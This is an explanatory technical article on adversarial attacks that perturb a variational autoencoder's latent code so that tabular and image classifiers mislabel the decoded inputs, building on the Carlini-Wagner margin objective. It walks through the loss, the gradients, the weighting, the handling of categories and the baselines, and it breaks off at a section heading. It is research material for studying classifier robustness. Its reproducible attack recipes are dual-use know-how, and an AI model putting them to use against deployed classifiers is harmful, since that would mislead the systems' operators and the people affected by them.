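# Carlini and Wagner attacks in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, and whether the results stay realistic

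## What do the Carlini and Wagner attack and the variational autoencoder each contribute?

An adversarial attack on a classifier alters an input slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example, in which adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda changes an image network's output to "gibbon", though a person still sees a panda. Most attacks change the input's own numbers, pixel by pixel or column by column. A latent-space attack instead changes a short code that represents the input. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that compress an input into this code and expand the code back into an input. To find the smallest change that works, the attack borrows an objective that Carlini and Wagner devised for images in *Towards Evaluating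 the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The hope is that the altered code will decode to something that resembles real data, which pixel noise usually does not.

### The attack on raw inputs

A classifier of this kind computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. The logit margin is the true-class logit minus the highest wrong-class logit. If a picture of a cat scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, the margin is 2. The classifier gets the picture wrong if a change to the pixels pushes the margin below zero.

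Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake "despite resembling a valid input to a human". The resemblance condition is needed because many obvious changes to an image, such as pasting in a photograph of a dog, would also change a classifier's output. An attack is targeted if it must produce one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

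To search efficiently, the attacker needs gradients, which measure how fast each logit rises or falls as each pixel changes. An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the network's architecture and weights, can compute them. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access throughout. They argue that this is realistic because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the result against the original.

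Calling a change "slight" also requires a way to measure its size. The L2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 grey pixels per image on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 0.1 in the L-infinity norm and 2.8 in the L2 norm, so which of these two changes is larger depends on the norm.

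Researchers usually compare the Carlini and Wagner attack with two simpler attacks. One is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues, which computes the gradient of the classifier's loss once and moves every feature by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε at 0.25, it raised a simple MNIST classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it projects the result back into the allowed region, usually the set of inputs within ε of the original in the L-infinity norm. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

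FGSM and PGD both fix a budget in advance and then raise the loss as far as the budget allows. Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that succeeds at all. Stated directly, the task is to find the shortest perturbation δ such that the classifier labels x + δ with the chosen wrong class and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Optimisers cope badly with the first condition, because a label flips all at once and gives no slope to follow. So they replace the condition with a penalty and minimise

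‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 length, f is the margin loss, and c is a constant that weighs the one against the other (they search for roughly the smallest c that still produces a success). Their margin loss for a targeted attack is

f = max( highest other logit − target logit, −κ )

and the untargeted form, which the latent-space attack takes over, is

f = max( logit margin + κ, 0 ).

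The confidence κ sets how far past the boundary the attack has to go. With κ at zero, the cat picture starts with a loss of 2, and the loss reaches zero when the dog score equals the cat score. With κ at 5, the dog score has to exceed the cat score by 5.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that the margin loss stays at zero once the attack has succeeded, so the optimiser then works only on shrinking the distance. Cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, never quite reaches zero, so it would keep pushing the input deeper into the wrong class.

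The choice of logits over softmax outputs has a large effect on the attack. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on 1,000 MNIST cases. In trials with randomly chosen target classes, a margin computed on the softmax outputs found an adversarial example 44% of the time, while the same margin computed on the logits always succeeded. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations had an average L2 length of 4.35, against 3.47 for the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner explain that the target logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, while the softmax output stays nearly flat for most of the way and then rises sharply. An optimiser starting at the original image therefore gets almost no gradient from the softmax at first and far too large a gradient later.

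The attack must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping pixels after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so Carlini and Wagner write each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays in range for any w, and any standard optimiser will work. They mostly used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their attack succeeded against it on every image.

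Nothing in this objective refers to what real images look like. The only restraint on δ, apart from the pixel range, is its length.

### The autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* as a way to learn how a dataset might have been generated. Its encoder takes an input x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of a short code, so each input corresponds to a Gaussian distribution over codes rather than a single code. During training, the network samples a code z = μ + σ · ε, where ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the decoder turns z back into an input. Computing z this way keeps the randomness outside the networks, so gradients can flow through both the encoder and the decoder.

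Training minimises the sum of two terms:

reconstruction loss + β · KL( encoder's distribution ‖ standard Gaussian )

The reconstruction loss measures how much the decoded copy differs from the original. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) use squared error for numerical columns and cross-entropy for categorical ones. They also add a third term, the error of a small classifier that predicts the label from the code, to separate the codes of different classes.

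The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the cloud of codes departs from the prior, the distribution that codes should follow overall. The usual prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. For Gaussian clouds, each coordinate adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the penalty, which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 adds 2, and one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 1.8. The penalty discourages the encoder from placing codes far out and from making the clouds too narrow, both of which would leave gaps between codes where the decoder has not been trained. With the penalty, neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar things, which a gradient search needs because it moves through codes that belong to no training example.

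*Beta-VAE* (Higgins and colleagues, 2017) introduced the weight β, and setting it to 1 gives the original VAE. Raising β makes the code space smoother but the reconstructions less accurate, because less information gets through the narrower bottleneck, as *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains. *L-VAE* (2025) describes the opposite problem at β = 1, where the reconstruction loss is so much larger than the KL term that training largely ignores the KL term. No setting of β avoids this trade-off, so an attacker who wants both a smooth code space and accurate reconstructions has to compromise.

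The attacks discussed here use the VAE as a tool to fool a separate classifier. Other work attacks the VAE itself. For example, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, alter an image so that the decoder reconstructs something else.

He and colleagues keep the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, computed on the classifier's logits for the decoded input, but measure the length of the perturbation in the code instead of in the input. The margin loss determines when the attack has succeeded, and the decoder determines what the attack can produce.

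### The data manifold

The case for searching among codes rests on an assumption about where real data lie. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) states roughly that data with D features often lie on a smooth surface, called a manifold, with far fewer than D dimensions. It gives a thought experiment in which every pixel of an image is drawn at random, over and over. This would practically never produce an image that a person accepts as natural, so natural images fill almost none of the space available to them. But a small deformation can always turn one natural image into another, so they are not isolated points either.

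In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate that each class of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs stored as 3,072 numbers each, has about 20 dimensions by one method and about 10 by another. The first method tends to underestimate unless the sample is enormous, but it would have to be off by a factor of a hundred to change the conclusion that each class has far fewer than 3,072 dimensions.

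It is less clear whether images lie on a single manifold. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the manifold hypothesis controversial but supports the view that it is approximately true of images. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that common image datasets fit a collection of separate pieces with different dimensions better than one connected surface. This is a problem for a standard VAE because its Gaussian prior covers one connected region, so some latent codes must decode to outputs that lie on none of the pieces.

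Noise would leave the manifold partly because so few directions stay on it. Around any one photograph, only 20 of the 3,072 independent directions lie along a 20-dimensional surface. A step in a random direction therefore has, on average, 20/3,072 of its squared length along the surface, well under 1%, and the rest points away from it. An attack's gradient is not random, so this count doesn't fully explain why an attack's noise would leave the manifold.

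Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested directly whether adversarial images leave the data manifold. They built a dataset of letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and distortions. Because they had written the process that generates the images, they knew the manifold exactly. They attacked a classifier with PGD and then searched for the nearest image to each adversarial image that the process could have produced. This was almost always the original test image, so the distance back to the manifold was about the full length of the perturbation, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They got the same result on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, though there they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours, an approximation they describe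 as crude. In handwriting data, the background pixels in the corners also never vary, so an attack that changes them produces an image unlike any in the data.

This is good evidence about simple characters but weaker evidence about photographs or tables, where nobody knows the manifold. It also doesn't show that adversarial examples exist only off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found some that stay on it, or on a learned approximation of it, by attacking codes instead of pixels, though these were significantly harder to obtain.

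Why classifiers have adversarial examples is still an open question. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to linearity: a tiny change to each of thousands of features can add up to a large change in a logit. Salvatore and colleagues find that the set of inputs a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, so every image is close to part of that set. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that key assumptions behind the geometric explanations fail in practice and casts doubt on whether high dimension alone is enough to explain adversarial examples. A latent-space attack can be used without settling this question, because it relies only on the narrower claim that ordinary perturbations tend to move images away from the data and decoded ones tend to do so less.

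### What "realistic" can mean

Work on these attacks promises outputs that are realistic, or imperceptible, and the words cover several different properties.

One sense of "realistic" is statistical typicality, which means the altered input would not stand out as an outlier among real ones. He et al. use "imperceptible" in this sense. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) had divided imperceptibility for tabular data into seven properties. He et al. adopt the one called deviation, which requires adversarial records to stay consistent with the dataset's distribution.

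"Realistic" can also mean that a person sees no alteration. This was the original idea for images, and norms are used to approximate it, though Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm measures human perception perfectly. An image can easily look unaltered without resembling the dataset, or the other way round. A faint speckle in the corner of a handwritten digit may escape notice and still be unlike anything in the dataset. In contrast, one of the on-manifold attacks of Stutz and colleagues removed the collar from a picture of a pullover. The result is an ordinary pullover, but anyone comparing it with the original can see the difference.

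Tables have no obvious equivalent to checking by eye whether an image has changed. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) considers a bank customer applying for a loan and gives a change to the number of pets as an example of an imperceptible change, presumably because no loan officer would check it. The L2 norm is a poor guide here. If a table stores a three-way category as [0,1,0], switching it to [1,0,0] always adds a distance of about 1.41, however trivial the switch, while a numerical column can change by any small amount. He et al. argue that an attack therefore tends either to leave the categories alone or to need a distance limit large enough to allow wild changes to the numbers.

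A realistic record must also be valid under the rules of its domain. A hospital record whose discharge date precedes its admission date is impossible, even if both dates are common and a statistical test accepts the record. A record either satisfies such a rule or breaks it, but a VAE learns which values tend to go together, and nothing in its training loss enforces the rule exactly.

Even an input with all of these properties may fail to be an adversarial example, because its true label may have changed. If an attack gradually turns a handwritten 5 into a clean 6, a classifier that outputs "6" is right. Stutz and colleagues' definition therefore requires the classifier's label to differ from the original label y, while y remains the most probable label for the altered input under the true distribution of the data. That distribution is known only for constructed datasets. In pixel attacks,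 a tight limit on the norm usually keeps the true label from changing, since a change too small to see rarely turns a 5 into a 6. A small step in the code may still change the true label, because a good code represents differences such as that between a 5 and a 6.

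## How is the attack run in latent space, step by step?

He et al. published their attack on tabular data in the journal *Applied Soft Computing* in January 2026. They train a VAE once and freeze it. Then, for each record, they use ordinary gradient descent to search for the smallest change to its latent code that makes a classifier mislabel the decoded result. The decoder, which sits between the code and the classifier, complicates the search, as do columns that hold categories instead of numbers.

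### The tables, the classifiers and the VAE

He and colleagues used six public datasets.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Records | Numerical columns | Categorical columns | Classes | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income level, from census data | 30,162 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Phishing | Whether a website is malicious | 11,430 | 57 | 29 | 2 | 16 |
| Pendigits | A handwritten digit, from pen coordinates | 10,992 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
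| German | Loan default | 1,000 | 8 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Electricity | Change in the electricity price | 45,312 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Covertype | Type of forest cover | 581,012 | 10 | 44 | 7 | 16 |

The VAE compresses some of these tables much more than others. It encodes the 86 columns of a Phishing record as 16 numbers, and the 8 columns of an Electricity record as 8 numbers. For Covertype, the paper lists 54 categorical columns, but it also gives 54 as the total, and 10 of those are numerical.

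They rescaled every numerical column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and kept 20% of each dataset for testing. The attacks ran on 500 test records from each dataset, except Covertype (497) and German (152).

The attack targeted three kinds of classifier. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of fully connected layers. A soft decision tree replaces the yes-or-no splits of an ordinary tree with probabilities. TabTransformer turns each column into a vector and uses attention to relate the columns to each other. The attack needs usable gradients, which all three classifiers have. An ordinary decision tree has no usable gradients because a small change to a column usually leaves the record in the same branch.

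The encoder looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each categorical value and passes the numerical columns through fully connected layers. It then joins the results and computes the mean and standard deviation of the latent code. The decoder outputs one number for each numerical column and, for each categorical column, a softmax probability for each category.

He and colleagues searched for the code length, layer widths and β that best reconstructed validation data. The β values they chose lie between 0.0001 and 0.01, far below the 1 of the original VAE. Such small values favour accurate reconstruction over a smooth code space, though the actual strength of the KL term also depends on how the software averages the reconstruction loss.

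To separate the classes in the latent code, He and colleagues use the small classifier in the VAE's training loss, which they call the classification head. A common alternative is a conditional VAE, which also takes the label as input and so can generate records of a requested class. They saw no need for one because their attack is untargeted.

### One attack from start to finish

For a record with code z, the attack looks for the δ that minimises

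λ · max( logit margin of dec(z + δ) + κ, 0 ) + ‖δ‖²

where dec is the decoder. The margin weight λ plays the part of Carlini and Wagner's c. The procedure is as follows.

1. Encode the record and take the mean of its distribution as z.
2. Set δ to zero.
3. Decode z + δ into a full record.
4. Run the classifier on that record and read its logits.
5. Compute the loss above.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and move δ a small step against it.
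7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until δ changes by less than 0.00001 in one step, or until 300 steps have passed.
8. Decode z + δ one last time and return the result.

He and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.1, λ to 1 and κ to 0 for every dataset and classifier. They chose κ = 0 to keep the change small.

Taking the mean in step 1 makes the attack repeatable, since a sampled code would start each run from a slightly different point. He et al. argue that the mean represents the record well because the encoder's distribution is usually narrow after training. This is plausible because their small β weakens the penalty on narrow distributions. They leave the alternative of averaging gradients over several sampled codes to future work.

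The search starts at δ = 0, where the decoder returns the VAE's reconstruction of the record, which already differs somewhat from the original.

The paper gives two versions of the distance penalty, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce the attack. The objective uses the squared length ‖δ‖², but the printed algorithm uses ‖δ‖. The gradient of the squared length is 2δ, which is zero at the start and grows as the code moves away, so this penalty resists the first small steps only weakly. With ‖δ‖, the resistance is the same at any distance because the gradient has size 1 wherever δ is nonzero. That gradient is undefined at δ = 0, where the algorithm begins.

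The other inconsistency is about whether the attack uses the classification head. In one paragraph, gradients flow from the head's loss to the latent code during the attack, but according to the caption of the overview diagram, the head is not used at that stage. The objective and the algorithm both use only the logits of the classifier under attack. This is the sensible reading, because a gradient from the head would target a different classifier from the one the attacker wants to fool.

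### How the gradient reaches the code

In a pixel attack, the gradient tells the attacker directly how to change the input. Here the attacker can only change the code, so the gradient has to pass back through the decoder as well. By the chain rule, as long as the margin loss is above zero, the gradient with respect to δ is

λ · Jᵀg + 2δ

The vector g holds the derivative of the logit margin with respect to each decoded feature. J is the decoder Jacobian at z + δ, with a row for each output of the decoder and a column for each latent coordinate. For a single latent coordinate j, the formula becomes

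λ · Σᵢ ( change in margin per unit of feature i ) × ( change in feature i per unit of coordinate j ) + 2δⱼ

A latent coordinate therefore gets a large gradient if changing it alters features that the classifier is sensitive to. With more than two classes, g also depends on which wrong class currently has the highest logit. On Pendigits, for example, an attack may start by pushing a 5 towards a 3 and later push it towards a 9 instead.

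Backpropagation, the method that also trains the networks, carries g backwards through the classifier and then the decoder, without the software having to write out J. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through both networks, and attacking one record can take 300 steps. The PGD attack that He and colleagues ran on the raw columns took 10 steps, and FGSM takes one.

A toy case shows what the decoder does to a step. Suppose the code is a single number z and dec(z) = (z, 2z), so the decoder produces two features, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always twice x₁. The starting margin is 3. It falls by 2 for every unit that x₁ rises, and x₂ has no effect on it. Then

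g = (−2, 0), J = (1, 2)ᵀ, and Jᵀg = 1 × (−2) + 2 × 0 = −2.

With λ = 1, κ = 0 and δ = 0, the loss is 3 and its gradient is −2. A plain gradient step at learning rate 0.1 raises δ to 0.2. The decoded record moves by (0.2, 0.4), the margin falls to 2.6, and the loss falls to 2.6 + 0.04 = 2.64.

A margin gradient step on the record itself would have raised x₁ by 0.2 and left x₂ unchanged, breaking the rule that x₂ is twice x₁. The decoder moves x₂ by twice as much as x₁, although moving x₂ does not help fool the classifier. The penalty does not include this extra movement. It is only δ² = 0.04, while the squared distance the record has moved is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

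At the next step, the gradient is −2 + 0.4 = −1.6, and δ rises to 0.36. The steps shrink as the penalty grows, and λ determines whether δ reaches the decision boundary at 1.5.

Adam, which He and colleagues name as a suitable optimiser, would give different numbers. It rescales the gradient separately in each coordinate, so its first step here would be about 0.1 however steep the margin was.

The toy case also shows a weakness in the stopping rule. Once the record crosses the boundary, only the penalty is left, so the next step pulls the code back towards where it started. At learning rate 0.1, a plain gradient step shrinks δ by a fifth. A δ of 1.6, just past the boundary, would fall to 1.28, where the classifier labels the record correctly again. The margin loss would then push it back out. The printed algorithm returns the final δ, so a search could find a successful change at step 250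 and still return a failed one at step 300. Saving the smallest successful δ along the way would fix this and take little extra computation or memory. Stutz and colleagues avoid the problem in their own latent attack by stopping as soon as the label changes, but the attack cannot then shrink the change.

In a real decoder, one latent coordinate usually affects many columns. This makes it hard to limit how many columns the attack changes, which matters if an attacker can only alter a few entries without attracting attention. Attacking the MLP on Adult, He and colleagues counted an average of 4.66 changed columns out of 12. They tried to lower the number in three ways:

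- They added a smooth approximation of the count to the loss. The average stayed between 4.65 and 4.88 at every weight they tried.
- They ran the attack as usual and then undid changes one at a time wherever the attack still worked. Across all datasets and classifiers, this reduced the count in only one case.
- They added the sum of the absolute changes to the loss. At the highest weight this cut the total change from 4.45 to 2.55, but the number of changed columns only fell to 4.55, and the attack success rate dropped from 51% to 29%.

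He and colleagues attribute the number of changed columns to the way the latent code mixes columns together, but there may be a simpler reason. Adult has four numerical columns, and a decoder almost never reproduces a number exactly. If any difference counts as a change, all four are nearly always changed before the attack begins, and the attack adds only about two thirds of a column to the count on average. In that case, no penalty on δ or on the decoded record could bring the count much below four.

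### Value ranges and categories

A latent attack on images doesn't need Carlini and Wagner's tanh function if the decoder's last layer squeezes every output into the range from 0 to 1. Any code then decodes to a valid image, so the optimiser can change δ without pushing pixels out of range. Stutz and colleagues rely on the decoder in this way. They also keep each coordinate of the altered code between −2 and 2, so that the search stays in the region that the prior covers well.

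The guarantee is weaker for tables. The decoder from He and colleagues predicts numerical columns with fully connected layers and a squared-error loss, and they describe no limit on its output. An extreme code could therefore decode to an age below zero, although training makes this unlikely for codes near those of real records. *TABCF* (Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues, 2024) limits the output by rescaling every numerical column to the range from 0 to 1 and ending the decoder with a sigmoid function, which cannot leave that range.

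Categories are harder to handle. A real record has exactly one occupation, but the decoder outputs probabilities, such as 0.6 for "clerk" and 0.4 for "manager". To get a real record, He and colleagues take the arg max, the category with the highest probability. This doesn't work inside the gradient calculation, because a small change to the code almost never changes which category is highest, so the gradient of the arg max is zero nearly everywhere. He and colleagues describe both the probabilities and the arg max, but do not state which the classifier receives during the search. For gradients to reach the code, either the classifier must receive the probabilities or the software must substitute an approximate gradient for the arg max.

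If the search uses probabilities and the final record uses the arg max, their logit margins can differ. Suppose a full switch from "clerk" to "manager" would lower the margin by 2, and a partial switch lowers it in proportion to the probability of "manager". The attack moves the probabilities from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4), which lowers the margin by 0.8 and crosses the boundary. The arg max then restores "clerk", which undoes the reduction, and the attack fails. The arg max can also help the attack. At (0.49, 0.51) the search has lowered the margin by only 1.02, but the arg max completes the switch and lowers it by the full 2. Pendigits has no categories, so it avoids this problem. Phishing and Covertype have dozens of yes-or-no columns, so they are more likely to be affected.

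When FGSM and PGD run on raw columns, they also leave fractional categories that need rounding afterwards. Rounding after every step instead of at the end is worse. Panagiotou and colleagues tracked one categorical column with seven possible values as DiCE, an earlier method that works on the raw columns, updated it. Each gradient step moved the value slightly towards another category, and rounding then moved it back. On Adult, 94% of the features that DiCE changed were numerical.

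Their own solution is the Gumbel-softmax trick. The decoder adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability and divides the result by a temperature before applying the softmax. The forward pass gives the classifier a definite category, so the classifier receives the same kind of record during the search as at the end. The backward pass computes the gradient as if the classifier had received the soft probabilities, which makes the gradient approximate.

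It is harder to tell how much this trick contributes. Averaged over five datasets, Panagiotou and colleagues' method reached the desired class for 99% of records, while REVISE, an earlier VAE method that rounds after each step, reached it for 54%. But their VAE uses transformers and REVISE's uses fully connected layers, so the rounding may not explain the gap. Their method also changed 27% of categorical columns on average, about the same as REVISE (25%) and another VAE method that rounds (29%). The methods differed more clearly in the numerical columns, where theirs changed 83% and the other two changed nearly all.

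### Other ways to move the code

PGD works in latent space with few changes. In the notation used so far, Stutz and colleagues solve

maximise the classifier's loss on dec(z + δ), with no coordinate of δ larger than ε

They used cross-entropy as the loss, set ε to 0.3, and took up to 40 steps with Adam. They also trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so that an altered code for a 5 would go through a decoder trained only on 5s. Their networks were VAE-GANs, which combine a VAE with a second network trained to tell real images from generated ones.

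He et al. adapted this attack to tabular data for comparison, using their own VAE, which covers all classes. They kept the settings from their PGD attack on the raw columns, with ε = 0.5 and 10 steps of size 0.05. Standard PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so if the gradient is −2 in one coordinate and −0.01 in another, it moves both by 0.05. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 would move them by 0.2 and 0.001.

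If the signs stay the same, ten PGD steps move every coordinate to its limit of 0.5. With 16 coordinates, the code ends up 0.5 × √16 = 2 away from where it began, possibly with much of that distance in directions that did little to fool the classifier. The Carlini and Wagner objective penalizes all of that distance. If PGD's records look less typical of the data, part of the reason may be the generous limit He and colleagues gave it, and a smaller ε or stopping early might narrow the gap.

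He and colleagues' other latent baseline, which they call DeltaZ, multiplies the code instead of adding to it:

altered code = z · (1 + Δz), coordinate by coordinate

*LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017) describes an attacker who intercepts a latent code on its way from a sender to a receiver. The experiments used photographs of faces labelled as smiling or not smiling. The main method learns a single vector, Δz, for all faces, which is added to the code to make an unsmiling face smile and subtracted for the reverse. Training minimises the sum of the cross-entropy towards the opposite label and the length of Δz. When the VAE was trained beforehand, the test classifier gave the altered faces average confidence scores of 0.95 to 0.98 for the new label, higher than its scores for the original photographs.

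A successful attack of this kind actually adds or removes the smile. The true label changes along with the classifier's prediction, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

The multiplicative version appears in the appendix of *LatentPoison*. It assumes that the sign of some coordinate separates the two classes, so flipping the sign flips the class. If the coordinate is 0.8, a Δz of −2 turns it into −0.8, while a Δz of −0.5 only shrinks it to 0.4. A coordinate at zero cannot move. The method has no obvious extension to three or more classes, so He and colleagues could not run it on Pendigits or Covertype. Creswell and colleagues had already found that it worked less well than their additive version, probably because the classes differ by a roughly constant shift in the code. DeltaZ is therefore a weaker baseline than the best method in *LatentPoison*.

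Some latent searches need no gradient, so they would also work on ordinary decision trees. Panagiotou and colleagues describe one called CCHVAE, which samples codes at growing distances from the original until one decodes to a record with the desired label. It uses a VAE that also takes additional information as input. In their tests it succeeded for 97% of records, close to the 99% for their own method.

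Other methods avoid running a new search for each input. Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, train a second encoder that outputs an altered code directly. They object that Carlini and Wagner's search takes a lot of computation. They also drop the Gaussian prior, which they say leads to codes that carry too little information about the input.

In an ordinary latent code, a single coordinate has no clear meaning, so it is hard to control how a change to the code affects the image. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020) instead alters a disentangled code, in which each coordinate is meant to control one recognisable property of the image.

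### Earlier and later versions of the objective

He and colleagues knew of no earlier VAE-based attack designed for tables. But Panagiotou and colleagues had published almost the same calculation a year before, for a different purpose. They look for counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise, such as a smaller loan or a longer job history. For a record with code z₀, they minimise

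max( 1 − logit of the desired class, 0 ) + ‖x₀ − dec(z)‖₁ + ‖z₀ − z‖₂

where x₀ is the original record and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. Their classifiers choose between two classes, and the logit here is the score of the desired class relative to the other. That makes it the logit margin with its sign reversed, so the first term is exactly Carlini and Wagner's margin loss with κ = 1. The last term is a latent penalty, without the square.

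The main difference is the middle term, with which the loss penalizes changes to the decoded record as well as to the code, so x₂ could no longer move without penalty in the toy case. Panagiotou and colleagues found that raising the two weights on Adult made the changes smaller and fewer but made the desired class harder to reach. They settled on 1 for both. They allowed up to 5,000 steps, and the search could stop early only after the record reached the desired class, a condition that He and colleagues' algorithm lacks.

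REVISE had already searched a VAE's latent space by gradient descent, with distance measured only on the decoded record. So each part of He and colleagues' method existed before. They add an untargeted version that works for any number of classes, and tests of whether its output fits the data.

VAE-based attacks had also been used on other kinds of data. *Generating Adversarial Samples on Multivariate Time Series using Variational Autoencoders* (Harford, Karim and Darabi, 2021) produced adversarial time series. In 2023, Stevens, one of He's co-authors, and others studied on-manifold attacks against models that monitor business processes. For photographs, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimises codes in the much larger VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using one classifier's loss to produce images meant to fool other classifiers.

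## How are the margin loss and the L2 penalty balanced?

The attack's loss adds two quantities with different units, a margin loss that is a difference between logits and an L2 penalty that is a squared distance in the latent code. The margin weight λ determines how much the distance can increase in exchange for a given drop in the margin. He et al. used λ = 1 for every record, dataset and classifier, whereas Carlini and Wagner search for a separate weight for each image. If the weight is too low, the attack stops short of the decision boundary, no matter how many steps it takes.

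### Two forms of the margin loss

Let m be the quantity the attack has to bring down. In an untargeted attack, this is the logit margin. In a targeted attack, it is the highest other logit minus the target logit. Carlini and Wagner write the margin loss as max(m, −κ), and He and colleagues write it as max(m + κ, 0). The two forms differ only by a constant:

max(m + κ, 0) = max(m, −κ) + κ

With κ at 5 and m at 2, the two sides are 7 and 2 + 5. With m at −8, they are 0 and −5 + 5. A constant has no gradient, so an optimiser takes the same steps with either form. The second form appears in *l2_attack.py*, Carlini's (2016) code for the attack, and in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a software library of attacks and defences.

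The choice does matter if the loss value is used to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner count a success when the loss is zero or less. With κ at 5, max(m, −5) meets that test as soon as m reaches 0, while the second form meets it only when m reaches the required −5. Carlini's code avoids the problem by checking the logits directly, after subtracting κ from the target class's logit.

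The name of the weight can also mislead. He and colleagues call λ a regularisation weight, a term that usually means a number multiplying the penalty, so that raising it makes the change smaller. Here λ multiplies the margin loss, and raising it makes the change larger. Dividing the whole loss by λ leaves its minimum in the same place and gives

margin loss + (1/λ) · ‖δ‖²

so the regularisation weight in the usual sense is 1/λ. An earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which Carlini and Wagner describe, did put its constant on the distance.

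### How large the weight has to be

A linear approximation shows what λ does. Suppose that, near the record's code, the margin falls by G for every unit the code moves in the most effective direction. G is the length of the vector Jᵀg, the gradient of the margin carried back through the decoder. If the margin starts at m₀, κ is zero and the code has moved a distance t, the loss before the boundary is

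λ · (m₀ − G·t) + t²

Its slope is −λG + 2t, which is zero at t = λG/2. The boundary lies at t = m₀/G. The code therefore gets there only if λG/2 is at least m₀/G, which means

λ ≥ 2·m₀ / G²

When λ is below this threshold, the attack converges to t = λG/2, where a margin of m₀ − λG²/2 remains. For any λ above it, the minimum is at the boundary, because past the boundary the margin loss is zero and only the L2 penalty remains.

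In the toy case from the previous section, m₀ is 3 and G is 2, so the threshold is 1.5. With λ = 1, the attack settles at δ = 1, where the margin is still 1 and the classifier still labels the record correctly. With λ = 2, the attack settles at δ = 1.5, where the margin is zero.

The threshold varies from record to record. It is proportional to the starting margin, so a record that the classifier labels confidently needs a larger λ. It is also inversely proportional to the square of G, so if the margin falls half as fast, λ must be four times as large.

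The threshold even depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all of a classifier's logits changes none of its labels, but it doubles both m₀ and G, which halves the threshold. The threshold also depends on the scale of the latent code, which each VAE learns separately. He and colleagues kept all parameters fixed to make their comparisons consistent, but λ = 1 may be a high weight for one combination of VAE and classifier and a low one for another.

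The analysis above assumes the squared penalty. With the unsquared ‖δ‖ of the printed algorithm, the slope before the boundary is constant at −λG + 1, so the code moves all the way to the boundary if λG is greater than 1, however large the starting margin, and stays where it started if λG is less than 1. The threshold for λ in the toy case is then 0.5 instead of 1.5, so λ = 1 succeeds with the unsquared penalty and fails with the squared one. Anyone reproducing the attack could get quite different success rates depending on which penalty they use.

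Carlini and Wagner derive the same condition for an unsquared distance, that 1/c must be smaller than the gradient of the loss. This condition also explains why a fixed weight works so badly for softmax-based losses. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, one such loss needed an average c of about a million to get past the flat region near the original image, but that weight is far too large near the boundary.

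### Why κ = 0 ends on the boundary

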